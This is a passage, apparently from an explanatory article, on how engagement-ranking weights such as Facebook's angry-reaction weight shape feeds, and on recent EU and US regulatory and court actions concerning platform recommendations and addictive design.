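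Facebook later ran something close to an experiment on one weight. An angry-face reaction had counted as much as five likes, but the company reduced its weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. The Washington Post reported that Facebook's data scientists then found less misinformation and disturbing content in users' feeds and no drop in users' activity. So the weight on anger had shaped the feed without noticeably increasing overall engagement, and we could not have inferred that the weight existed just from knowing that Facebook wanted engagement.

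### What regulators and courts have decided

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommendations. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling (using personal data to predict what someone will like). In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose such a feed and keep it. The apps had been returning people to the profiled feed. The court didn't need to determine what Meta's ranking maximizes, because the case was about whether users' choices lasted.

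In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor public record of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. This was its first fine under the Act, and it did not concern X's ranking. In January 2026 the Commission extended a separate investigation to cover X's recommendations, including the switch to a Grok-based model. The following month it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive, citing endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case and does not establish a violation.

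In September 2025, a US federal appeals court let most of a California law on "addictive feeds" for children stand while a challenge continued. The law restricts feeds that select posts using information about the user. It applies whether the company ranks posts for engagement, learning or anything else, so officials can enforce it without proving what a program maximizes. But it also requires parental consent for personalized feeds that parents might welcome.

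In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. Her case concerned the platforms' overall design, including automatic playback and endless scrolling, so the verdict doesn't show how much of the harm came from ranking posts by engagement.

Separating that effect would require experiments like the one on Facebook's angry reaction, in which a company changes one weight and nothing else in the design. Companies run such experiments constantly but seldom publish the results. Since October 2025, EU rules have allowed approved researchers studying risks to society to request internal data from the largest platforms, and the rules list the results of such tests as an example of the data they can request.
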